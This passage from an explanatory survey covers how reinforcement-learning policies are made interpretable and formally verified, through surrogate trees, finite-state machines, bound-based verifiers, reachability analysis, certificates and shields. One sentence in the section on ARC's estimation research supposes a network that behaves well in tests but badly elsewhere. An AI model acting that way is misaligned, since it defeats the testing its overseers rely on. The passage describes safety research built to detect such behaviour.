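They then fitted about 40,000 surrogates, which were linear policies, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks, to networks trained on control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. Trees chose actions faster than neural networks, which agrees with user studies that found trees easier to understand. But a small neural network could be smaller in bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

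No type of policy was best on every task. A small neural network best balanced simplicity and return on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and a tree did so on Pong. The surrogates almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on the robot tasks and Atari games. None reached the target score on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game whose state has 180 numbers.

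These measurements are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but they leave out much of what makes a policy understandable. A computer tests an unnamed mixture of inputs as quickly as it tests the angle of a pole, but a person finds the pole's angle much easier to think about. Kohler and colleagues checked their results against the conclusions of earlier user studies but did not run a new one.

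One way to get a smaller tree is to fit a large one and prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves on ten tasks. Their most successful method counts how often each node is used during runs and removes the least-used nodes in batches. If the return drops too far, it restores the batch and tries removing half of it. It needs this check because some rarely used nodes handle emergencies.

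On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, a tree's average return fell from 236.5 to 206.4 when it was cut from 1,024 leaves to 32. The network had scored 262, and 200 counts as solving the task. The return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank. It was 136.8 at 121 leaves and 168.2 at 31. Returns varied so much between runs that some of these swings may be noise, and anyone who picks the tree with the highest average will probably overestimate how well it performs.

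Even before pruning, the trees' size limited their performance. The half-cheetah tree had a return of 5,023, compared with 8,898 for its network, and on a walking robot the tree's return was 1,815, compared with 3,917. But on the ordinary version of Lunar Lander, the tree's return was 233 and the network's was 149. The tree may be a better policy there, but it is a poor description of the network because it behaves differently enough to get a higher return. Pruning can make the tree even less like the network, since the method keeps any cut that preserves enough return, whether or not the tree still acts as the network would.

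*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) makes only part of the policy readable. Its system, NEXUS, trains a separate neural network for each of several skills, and a short, readable program chooses which skill to use at each step. In Seaquest, the program chooses to surface if oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers. Otherwise, it chooses to rescue a diver if one is available and no enemy is close, and to fight in all other cases.

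This program has 4 rules and checks 3 conditions per decision. An earlier system that used rules to choose individual movements needed 16 rules and about 24 checks. The comparison makes NEXUS look simpler than it is, because its counts leave out the neural networks that steer and shoot. A reader can tell from the rules why the submarine is surfacing, but not why it has just turned left. The rules are readable because the designers put them in place before training, rather than extracting them from what a network had learned. A language model drafted them from the game's manual, and people corrected them where necessary.

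### Policies with memory

The trees and formulas described so far choose an action from the current state alone. A policy with memory needs a form that carries information from one step to the next, and the simplest is a finite-state machine. In one type, called a Moore machine, each memory state has an action attached, and a table gives the next memory state for each pair of memory state and observation. The policy that solved Sutton and Barto's short corridor by choosing right, left, right is a Moore machine with three memory states.

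A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of continuous numbers, which almost never repeats exactly. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turned such networks into Moore machines by passing the memory through a bottleneck, a small network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. They rounded each number in the code to −1, 0 or 1, so only finitely many codes were possible. They trained one bottleneck on the recurrent network's memory and another on the features that the recurrent network extracts from observations.

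Next they inserted both bottlenecks into the network, so that its memory and observations had to pass through them. If the score dropped, they trained the combined network further to match the original action probabilities. Then they ran it, listed every code that appeared, and recorded which code followed which. Each memory code became a state of the machine. Finally, they used a standard algorithm to merge states wherever this would not change the machine's actions.

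A memory code of 64 numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, but one Pong network used only 373 of them. After merging, its machine had 3 memory states and 10 kinds of observation, and it still scored a perfect 21. The next state depended only on the observation, so this policy didn't need its memory. The Bowling machine had a single kind of observation, so the policy's actions didn't depend on the screen. It played a fixed sequence of actions that ended in a loop. Koul and colleagues note that this is hard to tell from watching the policy play.

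The method worked less well on two of the six games. In Space Invaders, the score fell from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430. In Breakout, it fell from 773 to between 377 and 423, depending on the size of the bottlenecks. The new network failed to press the button needed to continue Breakout after clearing the first board. That moment is so rare that the bottlenecks had not learned to reproduce it. VIPER's weighting of states addresses the same problem in trees.

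The table also contains only transitions seen in the recorded runs, so the machine has no entry for a combination of state and observation that never came up.

Merging states makes the machine smaller but can make it harder to understand, because a merged state may have no single purpose. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that very different moments in a game could end up in the same merged state. The algorithm combines states when doing so doesn't change the actions, so it can merge an early rally in Pong with a winning shot.

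Danesh and colleagues therefore began with the full machine and at first simplified only how it was drawn. For instance, they replaced each unbranching chain of states with a single arrow, which left only the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One machine for Bowling had 630 states but 5 decision points. They then removed the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each removal that didn't lower the score by more than a set amount.

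In a Pong machine, the one important decision point came once per round and led to one of three loops. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position, which arose because the game starts odd and even rounds slightly differently. Removing all but one loop left the score at 21. In all seven Atari games tested, removing every decision point did not lower the score, so a fixed sequence of actions did as well as a policy that looked at the screen.

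Koul and colleagues described a Pong policy as reacting to the screen without using memory, while Danesh and colleagues later reduced a Pong policy to a memorised sequence of actions that ignores the screen. Both descriptions can be accurate because these games had no randomness. The same policy always produced the same run, so either the current screen or the step count was enough to determine the next action. In a game with random events, a policy that reacts to the screen would behave differently from one that replays a fixed sequence.

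On Lunar Lander, which involves chance, pruning achieved little. It cut one machine from 195 decision points to 184 and another from 249 to 230. The merged versions had only 41 and 19 states, but their returns fell from 180.4 to 165 and from 204.9 to 147. When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness added, most of the states from one run did not appear in the others. They suggest that their method may be inadequate for such games, or that the networks may store many separate action patterns.

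Readability isn't the only reason to want a finite-state machine. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), the aim is a policy whose expected return a computer can calculate exactly. Their method, Lexpop, trains a recurrent network in a simulator, fits a finite-state controller to its behaviour, and combines the controller with a known model of the environment. The result is a system with finitely many combinations of environment state s and memory state n, each with its own equation:

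V(s, n) = R(s, n) + Σ T(s′, n′ | s, n) V(s′, n′)

V is the expected return from a given combination of environment state and memory state onwards, R is the expected immediate reward, and T is the probability of moving to each next combination. An environment with 1,000 states and a controller with 10 memory states give 10,000 equations, one per combination, which standard software can solve. The network's memory can take infinitely many values, so the network's return generally has to be estimated from simulated runs.

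Hudák and colleagues also handle the case where engineers don't know which of several environments the controller will face. Software finds the environment in which the current controller does worst, the network trains on that environment as well, and the cycle repeats. They report that their method, Lexpop, outperforms existing planning methods on problems with many states. Lexpop fits the controller only to the network's behaviour, so the controller's memory states need not correspond to anything in the network's memory.

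### From the surrogate back to the network

A statement that is true of a surrogate can be false of the network. For example, the eight-leaf staircase tree for the braking car disagrees with the network on 5% of the area. At speeds between 2 and 2.5, the tree brakes if the obstacle is closer than 3.5, and at lower speeds it brakes only when the obstacle is closer still. So under the tree's control, a car travelling at less than 2.5 never brakes for an obstacle more than 3.5 away. But at v = 2.4 and d = 3.6, the network's score is 1.2, and the network brakes.

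Bastani and colleagues used a program to search for starting positions from which their 31-node decision tree could lose at toy Pong. The tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but the program found a position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wobbles and can miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position. After they changed the tree's action in the region that caused the failure, the program proved that the tree never loses. The proof doesn't cover the network, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether the network loses from some other position.

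High fidelity narrows the gap but does not close it. A surrogate that agrees with the network 99% of the time will disagree about twice in a run of 200 steps, and in the corridor a single disagreement made the agent fail. The agreement rate also depends on which states the engineer used to measure it. Agreement on states that the network visits may be a poor guide to agreement on the states that the surrogate reaches after its first mistake.

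An engineer can avoid the problem by having the surrogate drive the car instead of the network. Anything proved about the surrogate then applies to the car, as long as the model of the road is accurate. In cart-pole, a surrogate with a single test achieves the full return, but in Ringer and Tokic's work on the half-cheetah, replacing the network would have reduced the return by over 40%.

If the network stays in control, someone has to prove that the surrogate is equivalent to it, at least on all the inputs the claim covers. For the four-leaf braking tree, the proof is a short check of whether v exceeds d, so anything the tree shows about when the car brakes is also true of the network. For a large network, a proof by cases has to cover the same huge number of on-and-off combinations that makes exact trees so large.

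## What can be proved about a single decision?

A proof about a network can cover only one kind of decision instead of the whole policy. For example, an engineer might want to prove that the braking network always brakes when the speed is between 2 and 3 and the obstacle is at most 2 away. This claim is a step-wise property, which consists of a set of inputs (here, the rectangle with v from 2 to 3 and d from 0 to 2) and a condition that the output must meet for every input in the set (here, a score above 1).

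The rectangle contains far too many inputs to test one by one. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe two approaches. A program can search the rectangle for an input that violates the condition. The property is false if the program finds one and true if it proves that none exists. Alternatively, the program can compute bounds on the outputs that inputs in the rectangle can produce. If everything between the bounds meets the condition, the property is true.

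Neither approach needs a model of the environment, because the claim is only about the action. The set of inputs often represents sensor error. In one of the survey's examples, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. The set contains every sensor reading close to the true one, and the condition is that the robot doesn't drive forward.

### Proving that the car brakes

Interval bounds, which track the smallest and largest possible value at each step, are the easiest to compute. In the rectangle, 2v − d runs from 2 to 6 and v − d runs from 0 to 3. The ReLUs leave both ranges unchanged. Subtracting the largest value of the second unit from the smallest value of the first gives a lower bound of 2 − 3 = −1 on the score. The car brakes only if the score is above 1, so this bound doesn't prove that the car brakes everywhere in the rectangle.

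The bound of −1 is correct, but no input produces that score. The first unit outputs 2 only when v = 2 and d = 2, while the second outputs 3 only when v = 3 and d = 0. Interval bounds do not account for both units receiving the same speed and distance.

The ranges still show that neither sum is ever negative in this rectangle, so neither ReLU has any effect there. The distance therefore cancels out and the score is v. Since v is at least 2, the score is above 1 and the car always brakes.

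The network fails another property that sounds just as reasonable, which is that the car brakes whenever d is at most 0.5 and v is at least 0.5. At v = 0.8 and d = 0.5, the hidden activations are 1.1 and 0.3 and the score is 0.8, so the car coasts. This one counterexample disproves the property, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

### Splitting the problem

When bounds are too loose to settle a property, a verifier can split the set into pieces, compute bounds for each, and split again any piece that remains undecided. This is called branch and bound. Suppose a verifier uses only interval bounds on the braking rectangle and keeps halving the longer side of each undecided piece (or the speed range, if the sides are equal). It proves the property after dividing the rectangle into 12 pieces. The interval bounds are tighter on small pieces because speed and distance vary less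 within them.

A verifier can also split on whether a hidden unit is on or off, as an exact decision tree does.

Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. Suppose the distance can now be as large as 2.5. The second unit's sum then runs from −0.5 to 3, so the unit is off for some inputs and on for others. A linear relaxation encloses such a unit's output between straight lines. If the sum z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, the output never exceeds

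u(z − l)/(u − l)

This line meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. In the braking network, it is 3(v − d + 0.5)/3.5. Subtracting this from the first unit's output, 2v − d, gives a lower bound on the score:

(8v − d − 3)/7

The smallest value of this bound in the enlarged rectangle is 1.5, at v = 2 and d = 2.5, so the car still always brakes. Interval bounds give −1.5. The relaxation is tighter because it keeps v and d in the formula, so what the two units have in common partly cancels. In deep networks the gaps between lines and units can add up, so verifiers usually combine relaxation with splitting.

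All these methods are sound, meaning they never certify a false property, provided the software handles rounding errors correctly. A method is complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A single round of bounds is not complete, because it can end without an answer. Splitting the problem into cases until every case is settled can make it complete.

### Why verification is hard

In the worst case, the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network grows exponentially with the network's size. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A verification method that was fast on every such network would therefore also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

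One of these problems is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions. A network can encode such a list by making each variable an input x between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The outputs of two units, max(0, 2x − 1) and max(0, 1 − 2x), add up to 1 if x is 0 or 1, and to less than 1 otherwise. For the condition "A or not B or C", another unit computes max(0, b − a − c). When all the inputs are 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Other conditions have similar units.

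The network's score is the total from the first kind of unit minus the total from the second. With n variables, the score can reach n only if some choice of true and false values meets every condition. A verifier that can determine whether the score always stays below n can therefore solve the logic problem.

The hardness result is about the worst case, so some real networks may be easier to verify. Bounds often show that many units can't switch within the set of interest, as was true of both units in the first braking rectangle.

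### The aircraft networks and the competition

The standard test case is a group of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Julian and colleagues developed networks in 2016 to compress the system's very large table of advice. The version that most researchers test has 45 networks. Each takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

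Each network has 300 hidden ReLU units, which can be on or off in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. One standard property is that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. Like the braking property, this covers one output over a box of inputs, and it doesn't establish whether the two aircraft will stay apart.

ACAS Xu is no longer a good test for comparing the best tools. Marzari and colleagues report that many methods perform similarly on it but differ more on policies for cart-pole, Lunar Lander and a task in which one aircraft joins another in formation. As the number of properties to check grew, methods based on bounds outperformed exact solvers. All the policies tested were fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a fixed list of actions, so the comparison provides little evidence about other kinds of policy.

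Developers also compare their tools at an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 16 regular benchmarks and 9 additional ones. The networks range from ACAS Xu to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The difficulty of verification depends only partly on size, because even in a large network, few units may be able to switch within a small set of inputs.

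A tool earned 10 points for each property it correctly proved or disproved, lost 150 for each wrong answer, and scored zero if it ran out of time. The time limits for all the questions in a benchmark could total at most six hours.

The organisers generally didn't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce an input that violated the property. This is a fair test of counterexamples but a weaker test of proofs, because a false proof could go unnoticed unless another tool found a counterexample.

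Seven tools made the final ranking. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. NeuralSAT, which came second, uses a technique from logic solvers to record combinations of choices that lead to a dead end and avoid repeating them. The ranking compares the tools with one another but doesn't measure how much they could verify, because the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points even if it left most of the questions unanswered.

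Policies with memory are harder to verify because a verifier has to consider every memory state that some real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues point out that the usual bounds can include memory states that no history could produce, so a reported violation may be impossible in practice. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are also hard to verify because they use softmax functions, which don't divide into straight-line pieces as ReLUs do.

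### Finding every violating input

A counterexample shows that a policy fails, but not how widely. For the failed braking property, we can find every violation by hand. The score is again just v, so the violations fill the square with v from 0.5 to 1 and d from 0 to 0.5. An engineer could add training examples from that square, or write code that applies the brakes there.

Finding the whole set is harder than finding one member. In the logic problem, it would mean finding every choice of true and false values that meets the conditions, not just deciding whether one exists. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to such problems. The answer can also be a huge collection of small, irregular regions, which uses up memory and is hard to interpret.

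Approximate methods are much faster than exact ones. In the comparison that Marzari and colleagues report, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole violating region for VCAS, a system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. PREMAP, an approximate method, covered 90.8% of the region in 12.8 seconds, and RF-ProVe, a statistical method, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. On the harder task of joining an aircraft formation, PREMAP covered 78.7% in 656 seconds, while RF-ProVe covered 90.1% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%.

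The figures come from earlier work by Marzari and others, who developed RF-ProVe, so an independent comparison would be useful. The methods also offer different guarantees. RF-ProVe gives up certainty for speed, which may be acceptable when an engineer is looking for situations to retrain on, but is less so if the engineer plans to treat everything outside the reported region as safe. PREMAP's error was zero, but it missed 9.2% of the violating region on VCAS, so the inputs it leaves out aren't necessarily safe either.

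### Does knowing the mechanism make proofs cheaper?

The proof with interval bounds required splitting the braking rectangle into 12 pieces, but noticing that both units stay on gave a one-line proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether knowing a trained network's procedure can shorten proofs in the same way.

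Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. Each had one attention head, which gives every number in the list a share of attention and combines information from the numbers according to those shares.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found a simple procedure. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies the numbers it attends to, and the largest one gets the highest score. The order of the list hardly matters.

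They set out to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy over all 16,777,216 possible lists. Such a bound is looser than a step-wise property because it allows a limited number of wrong answers. They wrote 102 proof strategies, which used different amounts of knowledge about the procedure. A computer carried out each proof, and they measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations.

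| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the attention and copying procedure | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without linking shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. The network must be right on a given list if it is right on every list that draws on the same numbers, has the same largest and last numbers, and contains at most three different numbers. With so many fewer cases to check, the proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the network on every list, and the guarantee falls by less than five percentage points.

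The third proof finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which avoids checking every combination of three numbers. This can cause the same problem as interval bounds, because the worst cases for two parts may need different values of a number they share. To reduce the problem, Gross and colleagues split one part's contribution into an average, which depends only on the shared number, and a small remainder. They then moved the average into the other part's calculation, so that the average and the other part used the same value of the shared number. Without this step, the guaranteed accuracy was half as high.

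Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting the unexplained numbers that a proof had to take directly from the network. A proof that runs the network on every list has about a billion of these, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each list. The shorter proofs had between about 4,000 and 16,000. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that the simplified description fitted better.

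Many algorithmic explanations may fit the same network, but these proofs avoid that problem. The mathematical part of each proof applies to any weights the network might have, so an inaccurate explanation can lead to a weak guarantee but not a false one. Researchers can therefore grade an explanation by the strength of its guarantee without first showing that it is the only one that fits.

The shortest proofs had a more serious problem, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A simplified description leaves out small details of each weight matrix. If nobody can explain how those details interact, a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one case, the resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This happened in a single-layer network. Deeper networks have more places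 for errors to build up, and there may be no short explanation of why those errors usually cancel out.

In the study by Gross and colleagues, knowing the network's mechanism greatly reduced the computation needed for proofs, but the proofs that needed the least computation guaranteed an accuracy far below the true one. The researchers also failed to find a shortcut for the part of the network that copies numbers, even though they could describe what it does.

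### Estimating behaviour without proving it

A good estimate, unlike a guarantee, doesn't have to allow for worst-case errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that helped fund the compact-proofs study, is trying to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure.

We can calculate exactly how often the braking network brakes without running it, whereas ordinary testing gives only an estimate. Suppose speeds are spread evenly from 0 to 3 and distances from 0 to 5. The car brakes when v is above 1 and d is below 2v − 1. This region has an area of 6 out of a total of 15, so the car brakes exactly 40% of the time. An estimate from testing 100 random inputs would typically be off by about five percentage points.

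The potential gain is greatest for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find it. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

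ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use, and doesn't expect people to be able to read them. An explanation could be as long as the network's list of weights and just as hard to understand. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network there is an algorithm that, given a suitable explanation, does at least as well as random testing in the same amount of time. Random testing with 1/ε² runs has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so the algorithm's squared error must be no larger than that.

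An explanation could satisfy a simple version of this principle by just stating the answer. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to answer questions drawn at random from a large family, so that a short explanation can't list all the answers.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, the algorithm can't rely on unchecked inputs resembling checked ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, but its known structure suggests an average of 0. Random testing would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would include those hundred outputs in its average but keep its estimate of 0 for all other inputs, unless an explanation justified changing it. The requirement is meant to protect against a network that behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere.

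ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies ordinary layered networks with random weights. The method starts with the known input distribution and works out summary statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. These statistics include means, variances and more complicated relationships between units.

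In theory, this method needs about 1/n as much computation as random testing to reach the same accuracy on a network with n units per layer, if n is large enough. In the experiments in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that random testing did. But it often took longer to run, because ARC had made little effort to optimise its code for the hardware. It also scales less well than random testing as layers are added.

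The method depends on the weights being random. Training can create relationships between units that the summary statistics leave out, and ARC hopes to supply an explanation that specifies which of these to track. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

The same post explains why ARC wants to build the explanation during training rather than afterwards. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. If a network's weights could hide its procedure this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. Watching the procedure form during training might avoid the problem.

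David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, became sceptical of the programme and described its difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He considers it crucial, and extremely hard, to solve what ARC researchers call capacity allocation, roughly the problem of deciding what a limited explanation should include. A later reply argues that the current plan no longer needs to solve this problem, because it uses a family of estimators that become more accurate with more computing time. ARC has yet to show that this plan works on trained networks in general.

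Even very small trained networks are difficult to analyze. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC explained a 10-weight network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000 by checking the network's behavior on each region of its inputs. For a 32-weight network, a similar analysis that also used approximate symmetries was about as efficient as random testing.

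The same researchers also studied a 432-weight network that is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. They worked out what several of its units compute. For example, one unit tracks the largest number so far, and others track the largest number with one position left out. They used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's units are more densely connected, and the researchers haven't yet been able to turn what they learned into a good estimate of its accuracy. ARC says that matching random testing on this network would be a major breakthrough.

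## What can be proved about behaviour over time?

The braking network provably brakes at every speed from 2 to 3 when the obstacle is at most 2.5 away. A car that it controls can still crash. Suppose the network acts every half second. In each half second the distance d falls by 0.5v, and if the car is braking, its speed v then falls by 1. A car that starts at d = 4 and v = 3 does the following:

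| Time (seconds) | d | v | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | brake |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | brake |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | coast |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | coast |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | coast |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 | (collision) |

Every decision in this run is consistent with the proved property, which covers only high speeds. The car's own braking slows it below those speeds.

The network never brakes at a speed of 1 or below, and braking from a higher speed leaves the car still moving. The network therefore can't stop a moving car, so every car that starts out moving towards the obstacle eventually hits it.

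To find this out, we needed to know how braking changes the speed and distance, which is a fact about the car and not the network. Claims about behaviour over time concern the closed loop, in which each action the policy takes affects the environment and so the next observation. Proving such a claim requires a model of the environment, and the proof holds only as far as that model is right.

### Following every possible run

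Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and computes which states the car could be in after one step, two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains a collision, the car is safe for that many steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines two properties of this kind. An avoid property requires every run to stay out of unsafe states at every step, while a reach property requires every run to enter a goal set at some step. The paper's model also adds a disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind, and the proof has to cover every disturbance in a stated set. The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are right and that no real disturbance falls outside that set.

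For most systems, nobody can compute the exact sets, so verifiers enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. Suppose the car starts at d = 4 with a speed between 2 and 3. After one step, the distance is between 2.5 and 3 and the speed is between 1.5 and 2.5. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for a car that is 2.5 away and moving at a speed of 2.5. No such car exists, because any car that is 2.5 away started at a speed of 3 and has braked to 2.

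The next step builds on this error. The box allows distances from 1.25 to 2.25, but the true range is 1.5 to 2. The car is therefore still at least 1.4 away after one second, but this calculation can't prove it. One step later, the box allows 0.25 to 1.875, but the true range is about 0.75 to 1.5. Control engineers call this growth in error the wrapping effect.

A verifier can avoid some of the growth by treating several steps as one calculation. Over two steps, a car that coasts first ends up at 4 − v and a car that brakes first ends up at 4.5 − v, where v is the starting speed. These formulas give the true range of 1.5 to 2. But the calculation gets harder with each step it includes, exponentially so in the worst case. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) presents an algorithm that decides how many steps to combine, given a time budget. On models of a pendulum, a car and a mechanical oscillator,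 it matched the accuracy of earlier hand-tuned schedules in 20 to 70% less time.

Akinwande and colleagues combine the network and the equations of motion for all the steps into a single computational graph. Their verifier computes linear bounds through the whole graph, which preserves relationships between variables from one step to the next. It splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. They report large improvements over earlier tools, but write that the best existing solvers can't yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

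Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed number of steps, but it can sometimes prove safety for all time. If the set of states computed for one step lies entirely inside the set for the step before, the system can never leave that earlier set afterwards. If the sets up to that point are also free of collisions, the system will never collide.

### Properties with an order in time

Engineers often want more than the absence of collisions. They may want a car to stop eventually, or a robot to visit two rooms repeatedly. Temporal logic gives such requirements an exact form. It starts with statements that are true or false at a single moment and adds operators for time:

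- "next p": p holds at the next step
- "always p": p holds now and at every later step
- "eventually p": p holds now or at some later step
- "p until q": q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before that

For the braking car, an engineer could require "always d > 0, and eventually v = 0". The network fails both parts. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Another version, signal temporal logic, handles real-valued measurements and time limits, such as "the speed falls below 1 within three seconds". It can also measure how narrowly a run passed or failed.

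A program called a model checker can test such a requirement on a finite model of the policy and environment. If speeds are whole numbers from 0 to 3 and distances are multiples of 0.5 from 0 to 5, the braking car has 44 possible states. The model checker translates the requirement into a small state machine that tracks progress through the run, such as which office the robot has to visit next. It then pairs every state of the car or robot with every state of that machine, searches the pairs for a run that breaks the requirement, and prints the run if it finds one. For the braking car, it could print the table at the start of this section.

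The number of pairs can be very large. Six variables with 100 values each give 10¹² states, before counting any that the requirement adds. Marzari and colleagues point out that the combined system can be exponentially larger than the original, which makes long runs with many variables infeasible to check. Continuous quantities also have to be grouped into cells, and a coarse grouping can add runs that the real car could never make.

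The guarantee assumes that the model includes every transition that can happen in reality. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) stress that a proof applies to the model, not the actual system, and that engineers have traditionally checked by hand whether the two match. If the obstacle is another car that can reverse, the 44-state model leaves out the runs in which the car reverses.

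### Certificates that replace the long run

A certificate turns a question about a whole run into one about a single step. A barrier function, for example, assigns each state a number B that must meet three conditions:

1. B is positive in every starting state.
2. B is zero or negative in every unsafe state.
3. If B is positive in a state, it is also positive in every state that can follow under the policy.

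The first and third conditions keep B positive for the whole run, and the second then rules out a collision.

For the car, we can set B to the distance d minus the stopping distance, which is how far the car will travel if it brakes at every step. The stopping distance is 3 at a speed of 3, 1.5 at a speed of 2 and 0.5 at a speed of 1. Braking leaves B unchanged, because d and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Coasting lowers B by 0.5v.

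The braking network breaks the third condition at d = 1 and v = 1, where B is 0.5 and coasting lowers it to 0. A policy that brakes whenever coasting would bring B to zero or below meets the condition everywhere. A car with this policy never hits the obstacle if B starts positive.

That proof assumes a stationary obstacle and brakes that reduce the speed by 1 at every step. If a wet road cuts that reduction to 0.5, the stopping distance from a speed of 3 rises from 3 to 5.25, and a car at d = 4 can no longer stop in time. An engineer can require the third condition to hold for a range of braking strengths, but the proof then depends on that range.

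A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at a particular state, such as a car's target speed. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for systems that move in steps. The function must be zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step that starts away from the target. If a cruise controller halves the gap between the actual and target speeds at each step, the square of the gap is a Lyapunov function because it falls to a quarter of its value each time.

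These conditions usually hold only in some region around the target, so engineers also need to know that a run can't leave it. They can choose a limit such that all states where L is below it lie inside the region they checked. Because L only falls, a run that starts in one of those states stays among them. As with a barrier function, this assumes that the model predicts the next state correctly.

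For a neural network controller, the certificate is often a neural network too. Li and colleagues combine the policy, the equations of motion and the Lyapunov function L into one formula for the change in L over a step, and use α,β-CROWN to check that this change is negative throughout a box of states. The change is exactly zero at the target state, so the verifier only proves that it stays below a tiny positive number, and L could still rise slightly very close to the target.

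A certificate avoids the growth of errors from step to step, but someone has to find one first. Designers often train it together with the controller and add to the training data states where the certificate's conditions fail. If they don't find a certificate, the system may still be safe. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates shift the work of verification rather than remove it, because the certificate itself now needs a proof.

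### Overriding unsafe actions

A shield is a program that checks each action the network chooses before the car carries it out, and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The network can then remain unverified, because the car carries out only actions that the shield has approved or substituted.

The shield has to check more than one step ahead. If it rejects only actions that cause a collision at the next step, the car can reach d = 0.5 with v = 1. Coasting and braking then both bring it to d = 0, so no safe action is left. An emergency rule that brakes whenever the distance is below 1 fails in the same run, because it doesn't brake at d = 1 and braking at d = 0.5 is too late to prevent the collision.

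States like this one, from which no sequence of actions can prevent a collision, form the losing set. A working shield keeps the car out of it. For the braking car, the shield can use B to decide when to intervene, allowing coasting if B will stay positive and braking otherwise. It lets the network coast at d = 1.5, takes over at d = 1, and stops the car 0.5 short of the obstacle.

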